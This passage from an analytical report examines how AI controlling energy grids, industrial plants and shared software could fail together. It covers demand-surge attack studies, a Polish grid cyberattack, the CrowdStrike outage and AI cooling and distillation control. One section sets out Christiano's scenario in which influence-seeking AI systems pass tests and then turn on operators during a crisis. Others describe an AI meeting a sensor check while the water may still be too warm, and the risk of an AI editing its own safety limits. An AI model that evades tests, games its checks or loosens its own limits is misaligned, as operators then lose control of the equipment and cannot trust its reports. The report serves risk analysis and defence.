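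PV Tech's *EU identifies solar inverters as ‘high-risk’ in new Security Doctrine* reports that the EU has classed solar inverters as high-risk. Much of the debate concerns Chinese suppliers, and a European manufacturers' association told the magazine that around 80 percent of Europe's new solar systems use Chinese-made inverters. Moving control to European companies would address the fear of a hostile government, but it would not reduce the risk from an AI whose developers had given it a bad objective.

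Inverters have protective limits. For example, European standards require them to disconnect if the frequency falls below 47.5 hertz or rises above 51.5 hertz. But these limits are settings in the inverter that a company with sufficient access can change remotely, so they lack the independence of an interlock.

### From lost power to falling frequency

How serious the loss of 3 gigawatts would be depends on the grid that loses it. Large generators are heavy spinning machines, and when demand exceeds supply they slow down and release some of the energy stored in their rotation. This inertia covers the shortfall briefly, at the cost of a falling frequency. Engineers use a textbook formula for the first moments after a sudden loss:

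rate of frequency change = lost power × nominal frequency / (2 × inertia constant × system size)

System size here means the combined rating of the generators. The inertia constant is the number of seconds the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply power at that rating.

Suppose a 300-gigawatt grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds loses 3 gigawatts. At Europe's nominal frequency of 50 hertz, the frequency begins to fall at (3 × 50) / (2 × 4 × 300), or about 0.06 hertz per second. If a 30-gigawatt grid with a constant of 3 seconds loses 1 gigawatt, the rate is (1 × 50) / (2 × 3 × 30), or about 0.28 hertz per second. The smaller grid loses a third as much power, but its frequency falls more than four times as fast. At these initial rates, the frequency would fall by one hertz in 16 seconds on the large grid and in less than four on the small one.

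In practice, the frequency does not keep falling at its initial rate, because generators held in reserve automatically increase their output within seconds. When two French nuclear plants tripped in 2023, Europe lost 2.66 gigawatts and the frequency fell only to about 49.88 hertz, according to the SolarPower Europe study. By the formula alone, the frequency of a 300-gigawatt grid with a constant of 4 seconds would fall that far in about two seconds and keep falling. The reserves stopped the fall well before any automatic load shedding. If the loss is larger than the reserves can cover, or the frequency falls too far before they respond, the grid has to disconnect customers.

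So 3 gigawatts is not a fixed limit beyond which the European grid collapses. DNV found the grid quite resilient to sudden losses of generation. It was more concerned about abrupt voltage changes, which could cause protection systems to disconnect other power stations, much as happened in Spain. The effect on voltage depends on location, which the formula ignores. System size can also change during an emergency, as it did in 2025 when Iberia separated from the rest of Europe and had to rely on its remaining generators.

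Solar panels and batteries have no heavy rotating parts, so a grid generally loses inertia as they replace conventional power stations. Halving the inertia constant doubles the initial rate at which the grid's frequency changes after a given imbalance between supply and demand. Fast batteries can make up for some of the lost inertia, but the grid then depends more on the software that coordinates them.

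### Simulated surges in household demand

A sudden increase in demand affects the frequency much as a loss of generation does. In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) studied what would happen if someone gained control of many high-power household devices and changed their consumption together. In a small model based on the western North American grid, a 30 percent rise in demand tripped every generator. In a model of the Polish grid at its 2008 summer peak, a rise of only 1 percent, which they estimated at about 210,000 air conditioners, led to 263 line failures and cut off 86 percent of demand.

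A year later, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) repeated the exercise in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* with a much larger and more detailed model, and got far milder results. They modelled a real North American regional grid with over 5,000 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. They also modelled how long each protective device takes to act.

| Sudden change in demand | Result in the 2019 model |
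|---|---|
| 1 percent rise | Frequency settles near 59.9 hertz and no protection acts |
| 10 percent rise | Load shedding disconnects 5 percent of demand and the frequency stabilises |
| 30 percent rise | Load shedding disconnects up to 25 percent of demand, with no general blackout |
| 30 percent fall | Protection disconnects 25 percent of generation and the frequency returns to about 60 hertz |

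The two teams disagreed mainly because they made different assumptions about protection. The Princeton model of frequency had no automatic load shedding, which in practice would act before most generators tripped. Its model of the Polish grid removed a line as soon as it exceeded its rating, whereas real lines can often carry a moderate overload for some time. Huang and colleagues were also surprised that a 1 percent rise in demand could do so much damage, since operators have to keep enough reserve to survive the loss of their largest unit. Texas holds at least 2,700 megawatts of reserve to cover the loss of two nuclear units at once, while 1 percent of its peak demand is about 700 megawatts. Huang and colleagues suspected that the Polish model did not meet this basic standard.

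The 2019 results seem more believable for a large, well-run grid. But they come from a single system, which the researchers could not name because of an agreement with its operator. Some outcomes classed as "no blackout" were also bad. In the 10 percent case, the grid cut off roughly 4 gigawatts of demand about two and a half seconds after the surge, much too fast for anyone in a control room to intervene. The 30 percent case would need about 24 million air conditioners, and it left parts of the grid running at different frequencies.

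*MaDIoT 2.0* (2022), a later paper on the same problem, disputes some of this reassurance. It argues that existing protection may be inadequate against an intelligent attacker who knows the grid and its current condition. An AI system may need some of the same knowledge to dispatch batteries in support of the grid.

Operators can also buy more protection. In *Protecting the Grid against MAD Attacks*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2019) turned to defending against these attacks. In tests on a model of the New England grid, the Princeton team's methods made the grid robust to a 9 percent rise in demand but raised operating costs by about 6 percent (Route Fifty, 2019). The same article cites an official at a US government energy laboratory who thought such attacks were unlikely at the time but could become more likely. An operator might reasonably hesitate to pay the extra operating costs to guard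 against a kind of attack nobody had yet seen.

### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers targeted at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national cybersecurity teams, attributes the attacks to a single group whose only aim was destruction. The attack shows what can happen when many energy sites lose remote control on the same day, though the report does not describe the group as using a misaligned AI.

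The wind and solar farms lost contact with the companies that run the local distribution grids when the attackers damaged the equipment that carried readings and commands between them. The farms kept generating because they did not need this link to produce power. CERT Polska warns that the attackers had enough access to threaten generation as well. Even so, losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time, because they supplied too little power.

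At the large heat plant, security software detected and blocked the program that would have erased the plant's data. At a smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 residents, a steam turbine and the water treatment system stopped at about 7:00 in the morning, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. At about 7:30, operators began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups. The attackers remained in the network until about 10:10, but customers did not lose heat or electricity.

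Staff at the smaller plant did not recognise the attack at first. Maintenance was under way, so they blamed a contractor's mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other incidents, and the investigation took more than three months. The operators restored the plant long before anyone understood why it had stopped. With good backups, people can sometimes restore a system without first finding the cause, which is the slowest part of intervention time. However, resetting the controllers also destroyed logs that might have explained the stoppage. A misaligned controller would be harder to fix this way if the backup contained the same faulty objective.

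Similarly, the German turbine manufacturer Nordex and the German service company Deutsche Windtechnik cut their remote connections to wind farms in spring 2022 after attacks on their own systems. The SolarPower Europe study explains that the farms could continue operating because neither company operated them. Dependence on a remote platform can therefore be quite low, even when the platform reaches many sites. It would be higher if the grid were counting on an aggregator's batteries for the evening peak, since disconnecting the platform would remove power that operators had already planned to use.

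### Many trading agents on one grid

Danger could come from many separate AI systems reacting to one another, as well as from a single controller with many devices. Darius and colleagues explore this possibility in a hypothetical smart grid scenario based on existing research. In it, some AI agents buy and sell electricity for homes, virtual power plants and larger companies, while others help manage the grid.

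In one version, a favourable forecast leads several trading agents to buy electricity. The price rises slightly, and agents that follow price trends buy more. Trade publications report the increase, other agents read the reports and buy too, and the price climbs well above what supply and demand would justify. It may then crash after a power station fails or when some of the agents start to sell. All of this can happen while each agent is trying to make money in the way its owner intended, with no hidden aim.

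In another version, companies' pricing agents collude without any agreement. One agent raises its price a little, a competitor's agent learns that it earns more by following, and both keep raising prices. Other possible scenarios include chaotic markets, in which different kinds of agent produce repeated booms and crashes, and agents developing forms of communication that nobody designed.

Some evidence supports parts of this account. Darius and colleagues cite research on herding in energy markets during crises and extreme swings in the oil price, a warning from the British energy regulator about algorithmic collusion, and a simulation of car-charging companies in which AI pricing produced moderate collusion. They also caution that mature trading agents would not necessarily follow price signals blindly. Most of this evidence is about prices, and high prices do not by themselves overload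 power lines.

Devices that respond to those prices would link them to the physical grid. If thousands of home batteries and car chargers start charging when the price drops, demand jumps as it did in the Princeton simulations, but without an attacker. Whether it jumps far enough to matter depends on how many devices respond, how closely their timing matches and how much reserve the grid holds. An aggregator could reduce the risk by staggering its commands or limiting how quickly its total demand can change. Separate household agents would be harder to manage, because an owner could switch one off with little inconvenience, but the rest would carry on as before.

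## The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 and shared software

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at airlines, hospitals, police forces and other organisations. Most of these organisations had no physical connection with one another. They failed together because they had all given the same supplier deep access to their computers, so the failure did not have to spread between them. Infrastructure operators could come to depend on a single AI model in much the same way.

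### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of an attack. Unlike the inverter platforms, Falcon does not control physical equipment, but part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. An error there can stop the whole computer, whereas an error in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. CrowdStrike installed new versions of Falcon on its own computers first, then released them to early adopters and finally to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent new detection rules to all customers at once because they were meant to counter new attacks quickly.

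The fault had been in Falcon, CrowdStrike's security software, since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces it to a new type of detection rule that had 21 fields, although the program supplied only 20 values to match against them. In the tests and the first four rules, the last field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon did not read the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a rule that required it. Falcon read past the end of its list of values, and Windows crashed. The automatic check on new rules missed the error because it was also written to expect 21 values.

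CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. That was fairly quick, but the withdrawal mainly protected computers that had not yet received the file. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* acknowledged that some of the others kept crashing before they could download the correction. Someone had to start each of these in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows, and delete the file. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), over 97 percent of Windows machines running Falcon were back online on 24 July and about 99 percent on 29 July.

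Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update reached less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The update did so much damage because CrowdStrike's customers ran many critical services.

### Why Delta took longer to recover

Southwest and Alaska did not use CrowdStrike and cancelled relatively few flights, according to an Associated Press story published by KQED. American Airlines had trouble on the first day but had largely recovered by the evening, Travel Industry News reported. Axios' *Delta struggles to recover after industrywide airline meltdown* (2024) reports that by mid-morning on the following Monday, Delta had cancelled about 20 percent of that day's flights, American 1 percent and United none. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, compared with nearly 1,500 at United, according to Fortune (2024).

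Delta said that its staff had to physically reset 40,000 servers and that 60 percent of its most important applications, including backup systems, relied on Windows, PhocusWire reported. A backup offers little protection against a fault it shares with the main system.

The loss of a crew-tracking tool caused the longest delay. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said the tool could not process the number of changes that the shutdown had caused, according to CIO Dive. Without it, Delta did not know where its crews were and could not build a workable schedule. An airline's schedule is tightly coupled because each flight needs an aircraft and a rested crew in the same place, and a late flight can disrupt the next one. Bastian wrote that flights were more than 90 percent full that weekend, which left little slack for rebooking passengers, Fortune (2024) reported.

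Delta was seeking damages, so it had reason to emphasise the size of its repair job. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed the airline's outdated systems and its refusal of help. Both sides may be partly right. CrowdStrike caused the crash, but the crash alone does not explain why Delta needed days longer than its competitors to recover. Delta depended heavily on one tool and had no adequate manual fallback for it.

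### Shared components and how to limit them

The outage was a common-mode failure, and a simple calculation shows why these are easy to underestimate. Suppose 20 utilities each have a control system that fails on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 systems fail on the same day is effectively zero. Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures come from a component that all 20 share, and that a fault in it stops every system. The daily chance of losing all of them is then

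0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or about once in 27 years. Each system fails no more often than before, so a utility looking only at its own records would see no sign of the danger.

Staged release would probably have made the 2024 outage much smaller. If CrowdStrike had sent the rule to 1 percent of the affected machines first and watched them, about 85,000 would have crashed before the company stopped the release. Delta claimed in its lawsuit that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error, according to Reuters' Jonathan Stempel. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged release for detection rules, with a waiting period between stages, and lets customers choose when to install them, but customers in the last stage wait longer for protection against a new attack.

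Local rollback would have helped the machines that had already crashed. A computer that kept the previous set of rules and restored it after several failed starts might have recovered without anyone having to repair it in person.

Having several suppliers limits how many organisations fail together. If two suppliers each serve ten of the region's 20 utilities, a fault at one supplier stops only ten, although having two suppliers makes a fault more likely. This is worthwhile if the region can manage with half its utilities working. A single company benefits less, because to protect itself it has to run its own backup on different software and pay for staff who understand both systems.

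### When many operators use one AI model

Thapa and colleagues see shared AI models as a source of common-mode failure and want operators to be able to roll back a suspect model quickly. They also caution that verifying a component's origin does not prove that it behaves safely. The CrowdStrike update was genuine, so checking its origin would not have stopped it. A misaligned model that its developer released in good faith would also pass such a check.

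Suppose 20 neighbouring grid companies all use the scheduler that fills its reserve with unreliable old plants. A company that runs short on a cold evening would normally try to buy power from its neighbours, but if the cold covers the whole region, the neighbours run short too because their reserves have the same weakness. This can happen without any communication between the copies of the scheduler. A shared unintended goal could have a similar effect, since copies with that goal may respond alike to the same conditions.

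The CrowdStrike comparison is too reassuring in one respect, because the scheduler would keep running instead of crashing. Staged release only catches faults that appear during the stages. Even the CrowdStrike fault stayed hidden for nearly five months, through a stress test and four successful releases, because nothing triggered it. If a developer released the scheduler in stages over the summer, every stage could go well, and all 20 companies might be using it by the first cold evening. Rolling back might not fix the problem either, because the previous version might have the same flaw.

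On the other hand, operators give models different data and instructions, and one company may let a model control equipment while another only asks it for advice. A flaw that depends on a particular instruction would not appear everywhere, and a company that uses the model only for advice could reject a bad schedule. Customers could also choose how Falcon responded to threats, but those choices made no difference to the crash, which occurred in a more basic part of the program. A flaw from a model's training might likewise persist regardless of an operator's instructions.

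There is little public information about how concentrated the supply of AI to infrastructure is. Thapa and colleagues describe it as centralised but give no market shares. They say tools for listing an AI system's components are immature, so some operators may not know which model a vendor's product uses. Overall market share could be misleading anyway, given how much damage CrowdStrike's update did while affecting less than 1 percent of Windows machines.

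### Do different models make different mistakes?

Airlines that used other security software escaped CrowdStrike's bug. Buying AI from different developers may offer less protection, because their models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on two public sets of results, covering 349 and 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer, and more accurate models agreed more on their errors. One pair, from different companies with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

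*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with those of Claude and Gemini models on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in how the errors rise and fall. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those figures come from separate research. Some of the models' correlation may also come from the questions, since a surprising outcome makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction.

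*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so on about 14 percent the majority vote was wrong even though at least one model had the right answer.

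These results weaken the case for relying on a second AI supplier, or on one model to check another, although none of the tests involved running equipment, and models that make the same mistakes do not necessarily share a goal. Dung and Mai (2025) argue that layers of protection against misaligned AI work only to the extent that their failures are uncorrelated. An engineer who phones the reserve plants is probably a better check on the scheduler than a second language model reading the same list.

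### Christiano's argument about correlated failure

AI systems might also fail together without sharing a model. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how this could happen and calls the result a "correlated automation failure".

His argument starts with training, in which developers search through a huge number of possible ways for a system to behave and keep those that score well. Some of the resulting systems may seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would score well because doing its job is a good way to gain influence. Tests may not weed it out, since behaving well in a test also helps it gain influence.

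Companies and governments then give these systems more work. Now and then a system fails badly, but if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that could serve as a warning. Eventually society depends so much on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. From then on, an influence-seeking system may have more to gain from a breakdown than from continuing to do its job.

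Christiano expects the breakdown to begin during a crisis such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems stop behaving as intended and make the crisis worse. This puts other systems in conditions unlike those they were trained for, and they begin to fail as well. He thinks this would differ from a normal accident mainly because people would still face capable influence-seeking systems afterwards, and probably could not remove them.

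The argument holds only if training produces influence-seeking systems often enough to matter, and Christiano says he does not know how often it would. He notes that many goals could lead a system to seek influence. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to seek influence effectively.

Testers also have to fail to detect these systems. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that people who deploy an AI now often have to understand its work quite well, but that AI may take over this task too. People also have to lose their fallback. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that once people had delegated their work to an enormous number of AI systems, they would have no other options and would eventually be unable to reverse the change.

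Finally, enough systems have to turn against their operators at about the same time. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Richard Ngo objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would have reason to police one another. He compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at once, which might be disastrous, but that doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai replied that systems might act without close coordination, for example if they expected people to take their influence back, and cited the Chinese military commanders who became warlords in the same period. Ngo thought coordination would be difficult for systems about as powerful as companies but fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

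Ngo's objection is weaker if many of the systems are copies of one model, because copies with the same goal might reach the same decision without negotiating. But they would still have to recognise the right moment to act from different data at different sites. They would also need operators everywhere to have no fallback. After the July 2024 outage, Delta struggled for days without its crew-tracking tool, but other airlines were soon flying almost normally. Delta's staff could also still repair its computers by hand.

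## AI that adjusts industrial equipment directly: data-centre cooling and a chemical plant

In 2018 Google gave an AI direct control of the cooling in several of its data centres, and in 2022 a Japanese chemical company let another AI control the valves of a distillation column. Neither system needed a person to approve each command. Instead, engineers restricted what the AI could do before they switched it on. Such restrictions are the main way engineers address the worry that an AI controlling equipment might do harm.

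### The layers of an industrial plant

The lowest layer of an industrial plant's control system consists of sensors, which measure quantities such as temperature, and the valves, pumps and motors that change them. In the layer above, basic controllers each hold one quantity at a target value, called a setpoint. If the setpoint for a tank's level is two metres and the level drops to 1.9, the controller opens the inlet valve a little. PID control, a common method that dates from 1922, bases the correction on how far the quantity is from its setpoint, how long the gap has lasted and how fast it is changing.

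A supervisory layer chooses the setpoints. It may follow fixed rules, such as starting a second pump when demand passes a certain level, or use a mathematical model that predicts how the plant will respond. Interlocks and emergency shutdown systems are separate from these layers.

An AI can take any of three positions in such a plant, according to Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese manufacturer of industrial control systems.

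| Position | What the AI does | What remains between the AI and the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggests setpoints to an operator | The operator, basic controllers and interlocks |
| Supervisory control | Enters the setpoints itself | Basic controllers and interlocks |
| Direct control | Sets the valves | Interlocks |

Google's AI moved from advice to supervisory control. The one at the chemical plant took over the valves.

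### Google's data centres

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a data centre that loses its cooling must soon shut them down. From 2016, Google used a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and operators decided whether to apply them. DeepMind, the Google company that helped develop it, announced a 40 percent cut in the cooling bill.

The operators learned some useful habits from the system, such as spreading the work over more machines. But Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the recommendations took too much effort to apply, and that the operators asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. Google therefore removed human approval at least partly to spare the operators this work. The new system made a decision every five minutes.

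For each decision, the AI collected readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. It discarded combinations with uncertain predictions and those that broke limits written by the operators, then chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use. The AI ran in Google's cloud, and the control system at the data centre checked each command against its own limits before carrying it out.

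If the AI broke a limit, the system automatically switched to a neutral state. Operators could also leave AI control at any time, returning the site to its ordinary rules. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) described the change as handing control to the algorithm, while Gamble and Gao wrote that the operators were always in control. Both descriptions fit a human on the loop. Experiments on supervision address the separate question of whether such a person would notice an error.

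Dependence was low, because a site that switched off the AI would still have cooling and would mainly face a higher electricity bill.

Gamble and Gao claimed average savings of about 30 percent, up from 12 percent when direct control began. The savings were still smaller than under the advisory system, which they attributed to Google limiting the AI to a narrower range of settings for safety. All these figures are Google's own. The 30 percent is measured against past performance, so weather or other changes at the sites could account for some of it.

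*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later test that made a fairer comparison. DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane tried a similar AI at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and Trane's ordinary rules controlled each site on alternate days for three months. The researchers compared only hours with similar weather and demand, and found that the AI saved about 9 percent of the energy at one site and 13 percent at the other. Alternating days also kept the ordinary rules in working order as an automatic fallback.

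In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called a reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the Trane tests as reinforcement learning but leaves out Google's data centres, because Google may have used another kind of predictive control there. Luo and colleagues describe the two algorithms as similar. Whether they are called reinforcement learning makes little difference to the risk, because both systems search for the settings that score best within their limits.

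### The distillation column

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. The column at a plant owned by the chemical company JSR separated two substances that boil at similar temperatures, using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could disrupt the separation by suddenly changing the air temperature. Existing automatic methods could not control the column, so experienced operators set the valves by hand.

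Yokogawa and JSR trained an AI on a simulator built from the plant's design data, so that it made its early mistakes there. They then checked its behaviour against live data and past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred. They also asked veteran operators whether its instructions were satisfactory. When they connected it to the column, they kept the existing interlocks and prepared a plan for AI malfunctions. The AI ran the column for 35 days in January and February 2022. According to Yokogawa, the staff basically only had to monitor it, and the product was good enough to sell.

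The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and the plant formally adopted the AI in March 2023. By then the business had a new owner and a new name, ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI used 40 percent less steam than manual control, coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C over the year, and needed no replacement after engineers modified the plant. These are the companies' own figures, and Yokogawa sells the system.

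This AI had deeper access than Google's because it set the valves directly, without a basic controller in between, but it controlled only one column. Its operators probably also depended on it more. Google's sites could return to automatic rules, while the column had none and would need people who knew how to run it by hand. An ENEOS Materials manager said the retirement of experienced staff was one of the industry's main difficulties. The AI helps with that today, but the plant will depend on it more as those people leave. Yokogawa says that ending round-the-clock manual control improves safety by reducing stress and preventing human error, and it may well do so for as long as the AI works.

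The same technology has since moved to a larger process. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated AI agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia run by the oil company Aramco. The companies introduced the agents in three phases. In initial results, the plant used 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine, the solvent that absorbs the acid gases, and operators intervened manually much less. The companies were still evaluating the system at the time of the announcement.

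### One command, step by step

The Trane tests are the best documented of these cases, so they show most clearly what happens to a single command. The AI controlled 12 settings, including water temperatures, water flow and the number of pumps. It had to stay within 59 limits on its commands and 24 on the resulting sensor readings.

Enforcing a limit on a command is easy. At one site, the setpoint for a chiller, the machine that cools the water, had to lie between 40 and 52°F (about 4 to 11°C), so the AI never considered anything outside that range. A limit on a sensor reading requires a prediction. In one case the water supplied to the building could be no warmer than 45°F. The AI used ten neural networks to predict the highest temperature over the next 15 minutes and took the spread of their answers as a measure of uncertainty. A command passed only if

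predicted temperature + uncertainty ≤ 45°F.

The table applies this test to four possible setpoints, using invented predictions. The real AI compared up to 100,000 combinations of all its settings.

| Chiller setpoint | Predicted temperature + uncertainty | Predicted power use + uncertainty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39°F | Not calculated | Not calculated | Rejected, outside the range |
| 42°F | 42.2 + 0.3 = 42.5°F | 310 + 10 = 320 kW | Passes, but uses more power |
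| 44°F | 44.2 + 0.3 = 44.5°F | 290 + 10 = 300 kW | Chosen |
| 45°F | 45.1 + 0.3 = 45.4°F | 280 + 10 = 290 kW | Rejected, water may be too warm |

The AI sends a target temperature of 44°F to the building's management system, which runs its own safety checks and can change the command. The chiller's basic controller then raises or lowers the chiller's output until its sensor reads 44°F.

Suppose the chiller also has an interlock that stops it if the water falls to 36°F, because freezing water could burst its tubes. If the basic controller fails and the water keeps getting colder, the interlock shuts the chiller down, whatever the AI has ordered. As in the Spanish blackout, the shutdown protects the equipment but interrupts the service. The building loses its cooling until someone restarts the chiller or another one takes over.

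The Trane tests also had a safety switch, and the AI's commands had no effect until an operator turned it on. If the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, or could not find any permitted command, control returned automatically to the ordinary rules. Staff at DeepMind, Google or Trane could also disable the AI by hand. It could then resume only after Trane had turned the switch back on, so a misaligned AI could not have kept control just by continuing to send commands.

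### What gets through the checks

All these checks compare a command or a reading with a limit, so they cannot catch harm that occurs within the limits. The AI in the Trane tests looked only 15 minutes ahead, but some effects take much longer. For example, a chiller could switch on or off only once every two hours, so Luo and colleagues left the number of running chillers to a fixed rule. They also did not let the AI choose the chillers' starting order, because the work had to be spread evenly across the machines over several weeks.

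They could make these exceptions because they knew about the slow effects. The building managers could easily tell whether a situation broke a rule, but found it very hard to list every rule in advance, since nobody had ever asked them to. Xiao and colleagues call it "hidden infeasibility" when a real constraint is missing from both the data and the objective. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens, but the scheduler with the worthless reserve is a good example.

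The limits also apply to each site separately, so they would not stop an AI that ran thousands of buildings from starting all their chillers at once and causing the kind of surge that the Princeton team simulated.

False readings can also let an AI exceed a limit undetected. In the Trane tests, the sensor inside a chiller sometimes read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, although the water at both points should have been about the same temperature. A chiller set to 45°F therefore produced water that measured 43°F in the main pipe. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main-pipe reading to exactly the 45°F limit. Luo and colleagues present this as a clever correction for a badly calibrated sensor, and it saved energy. But the AI had only learned to keep the main-pipe reading within the limit. If the main-pipe sensor was the faulty one, the water was too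 warm even though every check passed.

The researchers also found sensors that were stuck on one value, gave physically impossible readings or used different units from the limits. They caught many of these faults automatically, but found others only by watching the AI closely. A second check helps little if it reads the same faulty sensor as the first, so an interlock needs its own sensor. Operators may underestimate the problem. The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that, on average, more than 90 percent of data-centre operators were mostly or very confident in their operational data.

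Finally, a limit works only if the AI cannot change it. In the Trane tests, the limits were entries in a configuration file. Yokogawa's control system includes software interlocks and can also work with separate emergency shutdown systems. An AI with permission to edit such settings could raise a software limit as easily as a setpoint, much as a manufacturer can change the protective limits in a household inverter. None of these companies reports giving its AI that permission. A separate interlock avoids this problem but is practical only for a few simple quantities, not for a set of 83 limits, some of which depend on the weather.

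People can also loosen the limits for good reasons. Luo and colleagues did so several times after noticing that the ordinary rules produced actions the AI was forbidden to take. This seems sensible, since the building had already handled those actions. Gamble and Gao also expected Google to widen the AI's range as the technology matured. But a good record is weaker evidence when the new range includes conditions the AI has never faced. A misaligned AI that performed well in mild conditions would also gain authority in the same way as a safe one.

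### How much control AI has in 2026

A grid company that forecasts demand with machine learning and one that lets an AI dispatch batteries could both say that they use AI in operations. The useful figure for judging leverage is how many operators let an AI issue commands, but few surveys collect it.

In April and May 2026, the Uptime Institute, which inspects and rates data centres, asked operators which decisions they would leave to an AI that had been adequately trained on past data. It received 613 responses.

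| Task | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Adjusting setpoints within fixed ranges | 35% | 31% |
| Changing the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of the tasks listed | 6% | 9% |

Eight years after Google began letting an AI adjust its cooling, fewer than a third of operators said they would allow roughly the same arrangement. The share that actually does so could be quite different. Donnellan and colleagues say few organisations have experience with AI designed for data centres, and those that do tend not to share their results. They expect opinions to change as operators try specialised tools.

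The high trust in alarm analysis may be misplaced, given how much operators in Ohio missed when their alarm software failed. More than half of the operators surveyed also struggled to find qualified staff. A shortage of skilled people makes automation more attractive and manual fallback harder to maintain.

Most other known cases of AI controlling equipment directly involve heating and cooling. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a system that manages cooling at sites of the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS, and another that took over the heating and ventilation of a 15,000-square-metre building in northern Europe in 2020. Buildings are a relatively safe place to start, since most warm up slowly and an uncomfortable office rarely endangers anyone.

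Evidence from energy sites is mostly anecdotal. Lee (2026), who heads the industrial security company Dragos, writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that early adopters are moving AI from supporting roles into the control of physical processes. He says some are exploring AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, at battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. He gives no numbers, and his company sells monitoring for such sites. Nozomi Networks, another security vendor, reports that 5 percent of survey respondents regularly used AI agents for the cybersecurity of industrial equipment and 16.2 percent were running trials. Those agents look for intruders, so the figures are weak evidence of how many plants let an AI control a process.

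There are few public figures on how many railways, water companies and grid control rooms let an AI issue commands. Some may already do so, and the battery aggregators have good commercial reasons to. But the documented cases do not suggest that AI already runs most infrastructure, or that operators are generally eager for it to.

Lee's most useful advice is that operators consider whether they could run by hand or on older systems if a vendor failed and its AI disappeared overnight. The sites in the Trane tests could, since they ran without the AI every other day. At the distillation column, it depends on whether the people who used to set the valves still work there.

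## Waymo's stalled cars in the San Francisco power cut of 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, had hundreds of cars in the area. Many stopped at dark junctions to wait for an answer from remote staff, who received requests faster than they could handle them. Unlike the AI systems that control cooling plants and distillation columns, Waymo's cars request human help whenever their software has low confidence in a decision. This worked well on ordinary days, but during the power cut a large part of the fleet needed help at the same time.

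### What remote staff do

Waymo's cars drive themselves, but when a car meets something ambiguous, its software sends a request to a remote assistance agent. The agent might confirm that a junction is safe to cross or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software checks the advice against the car's sensor data and can reject it. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the agent then takes a request from another car. Waymo gave this account in a February 2026 letter to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating remote assistance, and his office published it with other companies' replies.

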